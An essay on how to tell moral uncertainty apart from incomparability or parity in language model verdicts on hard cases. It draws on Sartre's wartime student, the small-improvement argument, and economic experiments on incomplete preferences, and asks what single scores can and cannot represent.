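# Distinguishing Moral Uncertainty from Incomparability in Language Model Verdicts

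## What can a hedged or middling moral verdict mean?

A language model's verdict on a moral case is its answer about which of two options is better, whether given as a choice, a score or a sentence. On a hard case, the model may hedge, score both options near the middle of the scale, or choose each about half the time. It may do so because it is unsure which option is better, or because it treats neither as better. The output can look identical either way, but more evidence or a better argument would help if the model is unsure and might be useless if it treats neither option as better.

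In his lecture *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, Jean-Paul Sartre (1946) described a much-discussed hard case, that of a pupil who had asked him for advice during the Second World War. The young man's brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, his father leaned towards collaboration, and his mother lived only for him. He could go to England and join the Free French Forces, or stay and help her to live. Anything he did for her was sure to have some effect, but the journey might achieve nothing, since he could be stuck indefinitely in a Spanish camp or reach England and spend the war filling in forms. Sartre found that neither Christian doctrine nor Kant's rule that one must treat people as ends picked out an option. Under Kant's rule, if the student stays, he treats his mother as an end but risks using the people who fight on his behalf as means; if he goes, the reverse holds. Sartre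 advised him, "You are free, therefore choose".

Suppose that a model reads this case, rates each option out of 100, and gives both of them 50.

A researcher could instead have collected the verdict through forced choice, token probabilities or free text. In a forced choice, the model must name one option, so an even verdict shows up only over repeated trials, when the model picks each option about half the time. Token probabilities are available before the model writes anything. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a researcher can compare the probabilities of "stay" and "go". Free text allows any answer, including that both courses are defensible.

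These forms can produce different verdicts, because the format alone can bring out or suppress a neutral one. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test with logic problems in which the given rankings settle some pairs of items and leave others open. In free text, a model labelled Claude-4.5-S almost never acknowledged when a pair was open. With a multiple-choice option for "not enough information to decide", all four models tested were nearly perfect on the open pairs, but three lost accuracy on pairs that did have an answer.

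### What "belief" means for a model

To say that a model believes something, or that it represents two options as equal, is to claim that its answers follow a stable pattern. The state that explains one answer also predicts the model's answers when someone poses the question differently. This claim does not require consciousness. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested for such a pattern in a range of models, using 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they collected 16 outputs, including stated probabilities, ratings, yes-or-no decisions and bets. They then inferred a single degree of belief per case from some of the outputs and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions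 ordered the outputs correctly roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, similarly treats belief as something that holds steady across related questions, while acknowledging that people still dispute whether language models have beliefs.

Every case in the experiment by Smolin and Wilder has a factual answer, because the patient either has the disease or does not. The inferred number is the model's confidence that a yes-or-no statement is true. A single number running from "staying is better" to "going is better" cannot represent the possibility that both are false. The method should therefore apply more easily to moral uncertainty than to incomparability.

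The philosopher Kangyu Wang is more sceptical. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang 2025) argues that a language model role-plays a decision-maker by predicting text, and that choice behaviour alone, even when it looks indecisive, cannot clearly separate incomparability from equality or uncertainty. This is a serious objection to reading much into a single score of 50. It less clearly defeats an inquiry into how the score moves as the case changes, because the score should move differently depending on which of these states it reflects.

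### Doubt about the facts and doubt about morality

A middling verdict may reflect the model's uncertainty about what would happen. The model would then be representing a spread of possible outcomes, and information about a safe route through Spain would change its scores. Two options can score evenly in this way even if their actual outcomes would be enormously different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a physician who has two drugs and cannot tell which will completely cure her patient and which will kill him. If a cure is worth +100, a death −100, and the odds are equal, each drug has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, so the drugs tie.

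Wang thinks the student's choice would stay hard even if he knew exactly what he would contribute to the fight and how his mother would fare. One possible reason is moral uncertainty, which is divided confidence about which option is morally better, assuming there is a correct ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy ties the term to doubt about fundamental moral principles rather than morally relevant facts. The student also had this kind of doubt, since he wavered between a morality of sympathy and personal devotion and another of wider scope but, in Sartre's words, "more debatable validity".

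A model could reach 50 by the same route. Let it place half its confidence in a morality that scores staying at 100 and going at 0, and half in a morality that reverses the scores. The averages are 50 and 50. A good argument for either morality would shift them, and further details about Spanish camps might not. (The averaging assumes that the two moralities share a scale. Whether rival moral theories do is one of the central disputes in the literature on moral uncertainty.)

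### When neither option is better

A model might instead be certain that the two options are exactly equal in value. Even a slight improvement to either one should then tip the verdict. Exact equality is implausible between things as different as a mother's survival and a country's liberation, but a pair of 50s doesn't rule it out.

Incomparability, in the broad sense, means that neither option is better and they are not exactly equal. Wang considers the student's choice incomparable in this sense, following an account by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who trace incomparability to multiple permissible orderings. It is reasonable to rank staying above going and also reasonable to rank going above staying, because one may weigh a mother's need against a country's in somewhat different proportions. A model in this state would represent a range of acceptable weightings that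 favor different options. To change its verdict, someone would have to alter one of the options enough that all the weightings favored the same one. A small improvement would often leave the verdict unchanged, and philosophers have used this observation to argue for incomparability.

The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks many such options can be compared. Most theories of choice allow only three relations between comparable options: better, worse and equally good. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, adds a fourth, parity. Two options are on a par when the difference in value between them has some size but favours neither. In her example, lemon sorbet and apple pie are delicious in such different ways that the difference in tastiness between them is not zero, but it favours neither dessert. A model that represented parity would be representing the result of a comparison. A large enough improvement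 to one option would change the verdict. On Chang's view, a commitment by the student might also change it, because a commitment can create a reason that he did not have before.

Chang uses "incomparable" more narrowly, for options with no value relation between them at all. She thinks a person can choose rationally between options on a par, but can only "plump" between strictly incomparable ones, meaning pick one arbitrarily. On her account, Sartre himself read the case as one of strict incomparability, because he denied that any values exist before the choice. A score of 50 fits both parity and strict incomparability, so a model's score could usually support at most a claim of incomparability in the broad sense, which includes parity.

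There may also be no determinate fact about which option is better. "Better" might lack a sharp boundary, as "heap" does, and in cases of vagueness it is neither true nor false that one option is better than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) describes a device of John Broome's that can be applied to the student's choice. It holds staying fixed and orders versions of going, from years of form-filling to a decisive part in the liberation. Staying is better than the versions at the first end and worse than those at the second. In a zone between them, neither "going is better" nor "staying is better" is true. If the zone contains many versions and both claims are false throughout it, the options there are incomparable; if both claims are neither true nor false, the zone is vague. Broome argues that all such zones are vague, but his argument depends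 on a principle to which other philosophers have offered many counterexamples, and Joseph Raz distinguishes vagueness from incomparability. A model that represented vagueness would treat "going is better" as a borderline statement, and a stipulation about what counts as better could settle its answer.

Some philosophers think one of the three ordinary relations always holds between two options, and hard choices are hard only because people cannot tell which. They may be right about morality, but a model's verdicts need not fit their view, because a model can treat two options as incomparable when they are not, just as it can assign high confidence to a false claim.

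### Sensitivity to wording and trained neutrality

A middling verdict need not reflect any view of the options. If a model always picks whichever option the prompt mentions first, and a researcher swaps the order on half the trials, each option will win exactly half of them, although the model has compared nothing. The model is representing a feature of the prompt, and a rewording that leaves the student's situation unchanged would change its answer. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) controls for the effects of prompt, order and label in experiments where seven models choose repeatedly between pairs of items, including the groups of people that a runaway car might hit in the Moral Machine dilemmas.

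Developers also train models in how to answer, and a model may have learned to stay neutral on contested questions. It would then represent the question as one on which to avoid taking sides. A different instruction, or a format without a neutral answer, could bring out a firm preference. *Are We Aligned?* (2025) had models choose between conflicting values, and the Gemini-flash models and phi-4 gave no clear preference between fairness and privacy in more than half of their responses. Trained neutrality, incomparability or ordinary doubt could each produce that figure. The models consistently put safety above both human autonomy and transparency, so a blanket habit of neutrality is an unlikely explanation, though a habit confined to certain topics remains possible.

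### Incommensurable values and incomparable options

Philosophers disagree about how to use the word "incommensurable". Wang and Raz apply it to two options when neither is better and they are not equal. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 1997 collection on the subject, Chang uses it only for things that no common scale of units can measure, and uses "incomparable" for things that cannot be compared. Her usage is safer because it keeps readers from inferring that things cannot be compared just because they have no common scale.

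Incommensurability does not entail incomparability, even in geometry. No unit goes a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square, but the diagonal is plainly longer. The same is true of values. Devotion to one's mother and the freedom of one's country are plausibly incommensurable, in that no exchange rate converts one into the other. But if the student's mother would miss him for a week and his joining would shorten the war by a year, going would clearly be better, even without an exchange rate. As Chang puts it, an option can be morally better without being better "by 2.34 units". Incomparability does entail incommensurability, since two options on a common scale could be compared by their positions on it.

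*Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF*, a forum post about training models on human feedback, makes the same point with an example closer to chatbots. Helpfulness and harmfulness may have no common measure, but refusing to explain how to build a bomb is still better for humanity than explaining it. So if a model answers the student's case by listing the different values on each side, this shows that it registers several values, but not whether it treats the options as incomparable.

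Options also have to be compared in some respect, which Chang calls a covering value. Staying may be better as an act of filial love and going better as an act of patriotism, and these judgments don't conflict. If a prompt asks for the "better" option without saying in what respect, a model can give a middling score even though it would answer firmly once the respect was clear.

### Being unsure whether the options are incomparable

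Moral uncertainty and incomparability can occur separately or together. Wang imagines ethics experts who agree, with full certainty, that several ways of weighting the relevant values are permissible. These experts face incomparable options without any uncertainty. A person torn between two moralities, each of which gives a definite ranking of the options, is uncertain even though neither morality treats the options as incomparable.

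A model could also be unsure which of these positions is right. It might have 30 percent confidence that staying is better, 30 percent that going is better, and 40 percent that neither is. Its ratings might then come out at 50 and 50, and in a forced choice, which offers no way to express the 40 percent, it might pick each option half the time. We should expect such mixtures, because many moral philosophers believe that some values are incomparable, and anyone who divides their confidence among rival moral theories will probably give some to that view. Sartre's description of the case mixes uncertainty with incomparability, since he spoke of values that are "uncertain" and of values "too abstract to determine the particular, concrete case".

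Chang grants that people who face hard choices are usually ignorant of something, but claims that this ignorance is not what makes the choice hard. Evidence that a model is uncertain therefore does not rule out incomparability. If its scores for the student shift when it is given more information about the Spanish camps, it was uncertain about the facts, but it may still rate both options at 50 once it has all the facts.

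## Does slightly improving one option reveal incomparability, or only ignorance?

Since a slight improvement to either option should break an exact tie, philosophers use one to check whether two options that seem tied are really equal. The best-known example comes from Joseph Raz, who imagined a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, where neither career seems better than the other. Applied to these careers, the small-improvement argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, has three premises:

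1. The law career is neither better nor worse than the music career.
2. A slightly improved law career is better than the original law career.
3. The improved law career is not better than the music career.

If the law and music careers were equally good, anything better than the law career would also be better than the music career, including a slightly improved law career. But the improved law career does not seem better than the music career, so the two original careers are not equally good. Neither is better than the other, so none of the three ordinary relations (better, worse or equally good) holds between them.

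In *Hard Choices*, Chang credits the first version of this argument to Ronald de Sousa in 1974. Leonard Savage had used a similar check in 1954, but only to distinguish preference from indifference. Chang adds that the improvement must be large enough to notice, because a person might overlook a trivial one. It must also be an improvement in the respect being compared. If the question is which career would make better use of someone's talents, a higher salary improves neither career in that respect, so it would prove nothing if raising the salary left the person's judgment unchanged.

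### The reply from ignorance

Suppose instead that one of the careers is better and the person doesn't know which. She will also decline to say that the improved law career is better than the music career. Say she thinks there is a 50% chance that law is better by 10 units and a 50% chance that music is. Now add a raise worth 1 unit to the law career. Law is then either ahead by 11 or behind by 9. The chance that it is ahead is still 50%, so she has no more reason than before to answer "law" when asked which career is better.

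She does not accept the premises of the argument, though. She is certain that one career is better, so she rejects the premise that neither is. She assigns a probability of one half to the premise that the improved law career is not better than music. She still sounds like someone who accepts the premises, because "I can't say that the improved law career is better" is easy to mistake for "the improved law career is not better". The test shows that she does not treat the careers as exactly equal, but by itself it cannot distinguish ignorance from incomparability. A researcher who tries small improvements on a language model faces the same limit.

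Chang has two replies to the suggestion that ignorance explains every such case. One is that you have authority over some comparisons, such as whether lemon sorbet or apple pie tastes better to you right now. You might find that neither tastes better, add whipped cream to the pie, agree that the pie has improved, and still find that neither tastes better. Chang thinks the same can happen with a more serious choice between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headaches, since you have authority over which hurts more.

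Chang's other reply is that we can act without knowledge if we are confident enough given what is at stake. A commuter can be confident enough that she turned off the kitchen lights to carry on without going back to check, but she would need to be much more confident that she had not left her infant in a hot car. Chang argues that a person can likewise be confident enough that neither of two options is better and that they are not equal.

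The dessert case is persuasive for tastes but less so for morality, because nobody's judgment makes it true that Sartre's student ought to stay with his mother. Chang also accepts that higher stakes make it harder to be sure enough, so her second reply is weakest for the gravest moral choices, where she extrapolates from easier ones. Her argument gives us reason to think that ignorance is not the only possible explanation when a small improvement doesn't settle the choice, but it doesn't show which explanation is right in a particular moral case.

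### What might be true of the two careers

Donald Regan has defended the view that one of the ordinary relations always holds, which leaves ignorance to explain the hard choices. This explanation needs few new assumptions, because everyone already agrees that people know little about how their careers will go or exactly how much each part of a life matters. That ignorance explains why a small raise doesn't settle the choice and a huge one does. The main difficulty is the precision the view requires. In a series of law careers, each paying one pound a year more than the last, law must stop being worse than music at some exact salary, although no amount of reflection would reveal which. It is hard to see why the line would fall there instead of a pound higher. Defenders can answer that many facts have exact cutoffs that nobody can find.

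Raz takes the judgment at face value and regards the careers as incomparable. This explains why someone who knows both careers thoroughly and has thought about them for years may still be unable to rank them. One objection is that if the careers are incomparable, the choice between them may have no justification. In Chang's example, a piano competition judge who gives first prize to Anastice over Beatrice must be able to say that Anastice has more musical talent. It would not be enough to say that she played the judge's favourite Chopin. If every justified choice rests on a comparison like this, and law and music are incomparable, then nobody could have been justified in choosing either. Elizabeth Anderson argues that norms of rationality can justify a choice where comparison fails, so the objection depends on how far justifying a choice requires comparison.

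Chang concludes that options like these are on a par, and she supports this with the chaining argument. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and their fields differ so much that calling them equally creative would be odd. A very bad sculptor, however, would be plainly less creative than Mozart, so those two are comparable. Chang thinks that improving the sculptor very slightly in a single respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable. On this view, if such improvements are repeated until the sculptor is as good as Michelangelo, he is still comparable to Mozart, and so Michelangelo must be too. If the small-improvement argument has already excluded the three ordinary relations, some fourth relation must hold between Michelangelo and Mozart.

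But Chang's argument looks like the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet removing enough grains does. Each step in her chain may seem harmless only because the limit of comparability is blurred, so she needs a reason to trust these small steps that would not also apply to heaps. Even if the careers are comparable, parity is not the only way to describe how they compare. Derek Parfit imagined two poets and a novelist competing for a prize. The novelist might be neither better nor worse than one of the poets, and the other poet, though slightly better than his fellow poet, might still not be better than the novelist. Parfit concluded that some comparisons are inherently rough. His "rough equality" could be read as an imprecise version of equality, without adding a fourth relation to better, worse and equal.

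John Broome thinks the blurring is the whole explanation. His argument rests on what he calls the collapsing principle: if it is false that B is better than A, and not false that A is better than B, then it is true that A is better than B. Suppose his line of options is now a series of law careers ordered from worst to best, and that "law is better than music" and "music is better than law" are both plainly false throughout the middle zone. Near the top of that zone, "law is better" should become borderline before it becomes true, since "better" has no sharp boundary. But "music is better" is still false at that point, so by the principle law is already better. The zone therefore has no borderline cases at its edge and must end at an exact point. Broome finds that implausible and concludes that the zone is vague throughout.

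More recent defenders of vagueness, including Henrik Andersson and Luke Elson, rely less on this disputed principle. They argue that evaluative words are vague anyway, so if vagueness can account for the hard cases, we don't need a more mysterious relation. On this view, it is indeterminate whether the improved law career is better than music, so the premises of the small-improvement argument are not true. Chang objects that a person facing mere indeterminacy could rationally settle the matter any way she liked, and hard choices do not feel like that. Broome denies that vagueness makes a choice unimportant.

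Hájek and Rabinowicz trace incomparability to disagreement among permissible orderings. On their account, law is better than music if every permissible ordering ranks it higher, and the two are equally good if every permissible ordering ranks them equally. A small raise can leave the orderings divided, which fits Raz's example. The account also allows for degrees, so if nearly all permissible orderings favoured law, law would come close to being better.

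It is less clear what makes an ordering permissible. If an ordering is permissible when it gets no comparison wrong, the account presupposes the facts about betterness that it was supposed to explain. If it is permissible when nobody can show that it is wrong, a single correct ordering might still exist without anyone knowing it, in which case the apparent incomparability would only be ignorance.

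Economists use a similar structure for people who cannot rank some of their options. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, summarise a model by Robert Aumann in which a person has a whole set U of value scales and weakly prefers A to B exactly when

E[u(A)] ≥ E[u(B)] for every scale u in U,

where E stands for expected value. Give such a person two scales, one placing law 10 units ahead of music and the other placing it 10 units behind. A raise worth 1 unit changes these figures to 11 ahead and 9 behind. The scales still disagree, so she still has no preference. These are exactly the figures that described the ignorant person. The difference is that the ignorant person assigns each figure a probability and can therefore average them, whereas Aumann's model supplies no probabilities for the scales.

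### Following expected value after the improvement

That difference should affect what the two people choose. Before the raise, the ignorant person's expected advantage from law is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0. After it, the advantage is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−9) = 1. She still can't say which career is better, but if she follows expected value, she should now choose law. Someone whose scales conflict has no average to compute, and nothing requires her to choose law. So a researcher could ask for a choice instead of a judgment and see whether a slightly improved option is reliably chosen.

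Caspar Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010) describes an attitude that is "insensitive to mild sweetening". A person with this attitude has no preference between A and B. She prefers a slightly improved A to A, and a slightly improved B to B, but still has no preference between either original option and the improved version of the other.

His puzzle arises when such a person does not know which option is which. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide which of two sealed envelopes gets the law contract and which gets the music contract, then adds a small bonus to the right-hand envelope. The right-hand envelope offers the same chances of each career as the left, plus the bonus, which seems a decisive reason to take it. But she knows that if she looked inside, she would find either law on the left and music with the bonus on the right, or music on the left and law with the bonus on the right, and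 in both cases she would have no preference. Why should she prefer the right-hand envelope now, if she is certain she would not prefer it once she knew its contents?

Hare's answer, which is also his title, is that she should take the sugar. According to *Hard Choices Made Harder*, the puzzle leads to an impossibility result, so no decision theory can satisfy every principle that seems plausible here. If Hare is right, we can't use sealed envelopes to tell our two people apart, because both should take the bonus. We have to show them the options. When they can see that the choice is between the improved law career and the music career, Hare's agent still has no preference, while the ignorant person who follows expected value has one.

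Even then the test can mislead, because it assumes that an unsure person maximises expected value. She might instead choose whichever option is more likely to be better. Since the odds are still even after the raise, she would remain torn. A person unsure between two moral theories that share no scale may have no expected value to maximise. The test can also make incomparability look like uncertainty. Someone who finds the careers incomparable still has to choose, and she might use the raise as a tie-breaker every time without thinking that it makes law better than music.

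*Hard Choices Made Harder* also distinguishes ambivalence, a state of motivation, from a belief about how the values of the options compare. A person could be ambivalent between law and music and have no opinion about whether they are incomparable. Her choices are more direct evidence about her ambivalence than about any verdict she has on how the two compare.

### Paying to find out

A person who doesn't know which career is better should also be willing to give something up to find out. Suppose the music career is worth 0 and law is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10. Without advice, she can expect 0 from either career. If a perfectly reliable adviser told her which was better, she would get 10 from law half the time and 0 from music the other half, for an average of 5. She should therefore be willing to give up as much as 5 units for the advice. After the raise, law is worth either 11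 or −9, so she can expect 1 by choosing it without advice. With advice, she can expect 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.5, so the advice is now worth 4.5.

A person who is sure that the careers are incomparable should pay nothing, because she expects the adviser to tell her only that neither is better. The same goes for someone who is sure that they are exactly equal, but a slight improvement would tip her choice. In principle, then, the two tests can be combined:

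| State of the person | Should she choose the improved law career? | What is it worth to her to learn the ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| Sure that the careers are exactly equal | Yes | Nothing |
| Unsure which career is better by 10 | Yes, if she follows expected value | 5 before the raise, 4.5 after it |
| Sure that the careers are incomparable | Not required | Nothing |

Someone who thinks it is vague which career is better belongs in the last row, because she believes there is no fact for the adviser to report.

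If the adviser also knows about the job market, a person who finds the careers incomparable might still pay, because she could learn that the law career is much worse than she thought. Amartya Sen called incompleteness "tentative" when it comes from limited information and "assertive" when it comes from unresolved conflicts of value, a distinction that *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) takes up. To separate the two, the adviser must offer only a ranking of the careers, with the facts about them held fixed.

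Moral questions pose a further problem because no adviser is perfectly reliable. Someone might be deeply unsure what is right and still refuse to pay for another argument because she doubts that any argument could settle the question. The researcher would have to ask what the answer would be worth to her if she could have it. Willingness to pay also doesn't rule out incomparability. A person might be 40% confident that law and music are incomparable, 30% confident that law is better by 10 units, and 30% confident that music is better by 10 units. If she gains nothing by learning that they are incomparable, perfectly reliable advice is still worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 units to her.

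### Experiments on incomplete preferences in people

Economists call a person's preferences incomplete if she neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. Forced choices are poor evidence of this, because a person who can't rank two options will still pick one when she has to, and someone with complete preferences could have made the same pick. Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, proposed letting people postpone the choice. He assumed that a person is indecisive between two options if and only if she strictly prefers postponing to committing to either option now.

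Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, tested this in two sessions a week apart. Subjects chose between a sure gain and a lottery with two equally likely gains, and could either commit in the first session or keep both options open until the second. Those who committed early received slightly larger prizes, so a subject who was merely indifferent should not have waited. Enough subjects gave up the bonus for Danan and Ziegelmeyer to conclude that preferences are "significantly incomplete". The amount of indecisiveness was stable across lotteries with different degrees of risk.

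The inference from delay to incompleteness has some theoretical support. *Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility* proves, under standard assumptions, that if a person keeps her options open whenever she is in doubt, even the smallest amount of indecisiveness makes her value flexibility in general. But a person who expects to know her preferences better in a week also has a reason to pay for delay, and Danan connects the wish for flexibility with uncertainty about one's tastes. By the reasoning about the adviser, we should expect people to pay for delay when they are ignorant, so their doing so may be better evidence of ignorance than of incomparability.

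Costa-Gomes and colleagues came closer to testing this, though they did not design their study to do so. They offered people menus of two to five headsets with similar prices and different features. In one group, subjects could answer "I'm not choosing now" and pay a charge if that menu was later drawn for their reward. In the first experiment, the charge was £1 and subjects could try out the headsets before making their final choice. In the second, it was 50p and they received no new information. If people deferred to learn about the headsets, deferral should have been less common in the second experiment. The researchers found no significant difference, and across both experiments, 35% of the 154 analysed subjects who could defer did so at least once.

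This suggests that many people defer for reasons other than getting facts about the product. The evidence is weak because the charge also fell between the experiments, which would have encouraged deferral. People could also use the extra time to think, so they may have deferred because they were unsure what they liked. In the first experiment, the researchers also excluded 58 subjects who had deferred when the menu contained a single headset and they had nothing to compare. Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that deferral alone cannot identify incomplete preferences. Later experiments have still used the method. For example, *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) applies it to lotteries without the week's delay.

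Another approach is to offer people a coin toss. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, had subjects choose between two urns of 100 red and black balls, with a prize of €15 for drawing the right colour. Subjects knew the mixture in one urn, which changed by 5 balls at a time over 21 decisions, but not the mixture in the other, which stayed the same. In every decision they could also say they were indifferent, in which case a fair random device chose an urn for them.

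This is a laboratory version of the small-improvement test. A person who is exactly indifferent between the urns when the known one has 40 winning balls should prefer the known urn when it has 45, so she should choose the random device at most once. Of the 35 subjects Cettolin and Riedl analysed, 48% chose it at least twice. When they replaced the unknown urn with a sure €7.50, 90% of subjects chose the device at most once, so carelessness about small differences probably does not explain the result. When they raised the unknown urn's prize to €20, subjects tended to choose the device when the known urn had better odds than before, as expected if they had a range of estimates for the unknown urn and could not settle on one.

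However, some people simply like to randomise. The working paper treated repeated use of the device as a sign of incomplete preferences, but the published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019), is more cautious. A further experiment separated the two explanations, partly by checking whether subjects would pay a small amount to have the device choose. Among those who had used it repeatedly, about half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, about a third as if they preferred randomising, and the rest were consistent with both. About half of all participants had used the device repeatedly, so only about a quarter of the total behaved in a way that pointed to incompleteness alone. Even for them, the source was doubt about a fact, which counting the balls in the second urn would have removed.

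Genuine indifference is common too. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 subjects choose as many items as they liked from menus of gift-card bundles, each worth £20. The choices of 100 subjects were close to consistent with a complete ranking, and 83% of those rankings contained at least one tie. He did not test whether slightly improving a tied bundle would break the tie, as it would under indifference, so some of the ties might not be indifference.

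Nielsen and Rigotti tried to test directly whether doubt about the facts explains why people cannot rank some options. Their lotteries depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day on a future date would be a verb. Subjects could state a preference, state indifference or say that they did not know. The researchers used the stated preferences to predict each subject's choice in a new question and paid the subject based on that prediction, which gave subjects a reason to state only their true preferences. In the main sample, 39% said at least once that they could not rank two lotteries, although this happened in only about 3% of comparisons. Among other subjects, who faced more complex and ambiguous lotteries, the share was 76%.

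Of the subjects who were unsure how likely the word of the day was to be a verb, 43% reported a pair they could not rank, compared with 36% of those who were sure. When the researchers told subjects the probability, the share was about the same as in the main sample. They concluded that most of the incompleteness came from "imprecise tastes" rather than imprecise beliefs about the word of the day, so giving people more information about the odds would do little to help them decide.

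But imprecise tastes can be a kind of ignorance. Nielsen and Rigotti give the example of a person who cannot choose between two insurance policies because she is unsure how much risk she can tolerate. She may have a definite tolerance for risk that she has not yet discovered, or she may have no definite tolerance. In either case, she could answer in their experiment that she did not know.

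## What is lost when a hard case is reduced to one score?

Nielsen and Rigotti let their subjects answer that they did not know which lottery they preferred. A pair of scores cannot express that answer. Write s(A) for the score of option A, and read "A is better than B" as s(A) > s(B). Any two real numbers are either ordered or equal, so for every pair of options exactly one of these holds:

s(A) > s(B), s(A) < s(B), or s(A) = s(B).

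If two options each get a single score, then either one is better or the two are exactly equal, which is the assumption of completeness. This follows without any premise about morality or where the scores came from, so it applies equally to ratings out of 100, probabilities and the rewards developers use in training.

Scores also rule out one possible result of the small-improvement test. If s(A) = s(B), any improvement that raises A's score puts it ahead of B. No set of scores can therefore match Raz's judgment that neither the law career nor the music career is better, even after one is slightly improved.

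Decision theorists have long known that they make this assumption. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that the expected value of a single utility function can capture a person's preferences between gambles if and only if those preferences satisfy four axioms, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) lists as completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) quotes Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory.

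The assumption is also common in reinforcement learning, where a system learns to maximise a numerical reward. According to the field's "reward hypothesis", any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of such rewards. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts this hypothesis can encode only goals that exclude incomparability. Chang similarly objects in *The Parity Model*, a page from Oxford's Faculty of Law, that most AI systems allow only the three ordinary relations between options.

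Letting people answer that they are indecisive doesn't by itself remove the assumption that their preferences are complete. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) allows that answer when people compare two items, but it still treats their preferences as complete and gives each person one underlying utility function.

### One weight or a range of weights

Suppose a model scores the student's two options on care for his mother and on the freedom of his country. Staying (A) scores 8 and 2, and going (B) scores 3 and 7. If care for his mother has weight w and his country's freedom has weight 1 − w, the totals are

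A: 8w + 2(1 − w)
B: 3w + 7(1 − w)

and A's lead over B is 10w − 5. At w = 0.5, both options total 5.0. If w may lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, A's lead runs from −1 to +1.

The model might have this range because it is unsure of the one right weight. Staying is then either better or worse than going, and learning the right weight would raise the score of the model's choice by 0.25 points on average if every weight in the range is equally likely. Or the model might treat every weight in the range as equally permissible, in which case the options are incomparable and there is no right weight to learn. Each option averages 5.0 in both cases. So do two options that each score 5 on both values, though those are exactly equal at every weight.

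Beliefs about what would happen can also span a range. *The shape of incomplete preferences* shows that when someone's preferences are incomplete, representing them may require a set of pairs, each combining a probability distribution with a utility function. The pairs may differ in their probabilities, their utilities or both, and a single score doesn't record these differences.

If A's first score rises from 8 to 8.2, A (staying) is better at the average weight, by 5.1 to 5.0. But its lead still ranges from −0.92 to +1.12, so which option is better still depends on the weight. If the range reflects uncertainty about the right weight, a model that follows expected value has a reason to favour staying. If all the weights are permissible, staying is not better, and its first score would have to pass 10.5 for it to be ahead at every weight. Even the direction of the averaged verdict depends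 on the second decimal place of w, since at 0.49 going is ahead by 5.040 to 5.038.

A single score can leave close cases undecided if an option counts as better only when its score is higher by some margin. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, distinguish this from incomparability, because the margin represents a limited ability to tell similar scores apart. In the example, at w = 0.5, the improved A leads both B and the original A by 0.1. Any margin wide enough to leave the improved A and B undecided therefore also leaves the two versions of A undecided, although the improved A is better than the original at every weight in the range.

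### Goodman's "hard limits" argument

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, argues from completeness that AI cannot resolve hard choices. He accepts Chang's view that the options in a hard choice are on a par. He argues that machine learning always needs an objective function, which turns everything good and bad about a result into one number so that a computer can rank the candidates. Since one number can only be greater than, less than or equal to another, numbers cannot represent parity. Goodman also concludes that people should not delegate hard choices to AI, because resolving one takes a commitment that only a moral agent can make.

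Goodman's main example is fairness in hiring. The designers of a hiring algorithm can choose from more than twenty mathematical definitions of fairness, and Kleinberg and colleagues showed that three appealing conditions cannot in general all hold at once. He infers that some conceptions of fairness are on a par, so the designers must commit to one. But the conflict doesn't establish parity, because one condition might matter more than the others in hiring, whether or not the designers know it.

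The argument also moves too quickly from how a system learns to what it can represent. A language model learns to maximise a number that ranks its answers, not the options those answers are about. Suppose a developer gives a reward of 0.2 for "staying is better", 0.2 for "going is better" and 0.9 for "neither is better". These rewards let any two answers be compared, yet a model that maximises them will report that neither option is better. In the logic problems of *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, language models did report that a pair was open once they had a multiple-choice answer for it. Wang notes that Goodman wrote before ChatGPT and does not discuss language models, which can describe a choice as hard and explain what favours each side.

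Goodman's argument still applies when someone reads the numbers as a comparison of the options themselves. A developer might assign one reward to staying and another to going, or a researcher might ask for a rating of each. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the narrower point that a single-number reward cannot represent preferences that are incomplete because they draw on several incommensurable scales of value.

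### Entropy, weighted sums and Pareto fronts

Wang agrees with Goodman that current AI agents cannot identify hard choices, but he argues for it from the particular methods that engineers use.

One proposal he rejects is that high entropy reveals a hard choice. If a model picks staying with probability p, the entropy of its choice is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A 50/50 split has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 10/90 split has about 0.47 bits. Entropy depends only on p, so a 50/50 split has the same entropy whether it comes from doubt, incomparability, exact equality or the order of the options in the prompt. Wang is right about any single distribution. Methods that split entropy into parts need more information, such as several distributions for the same case.

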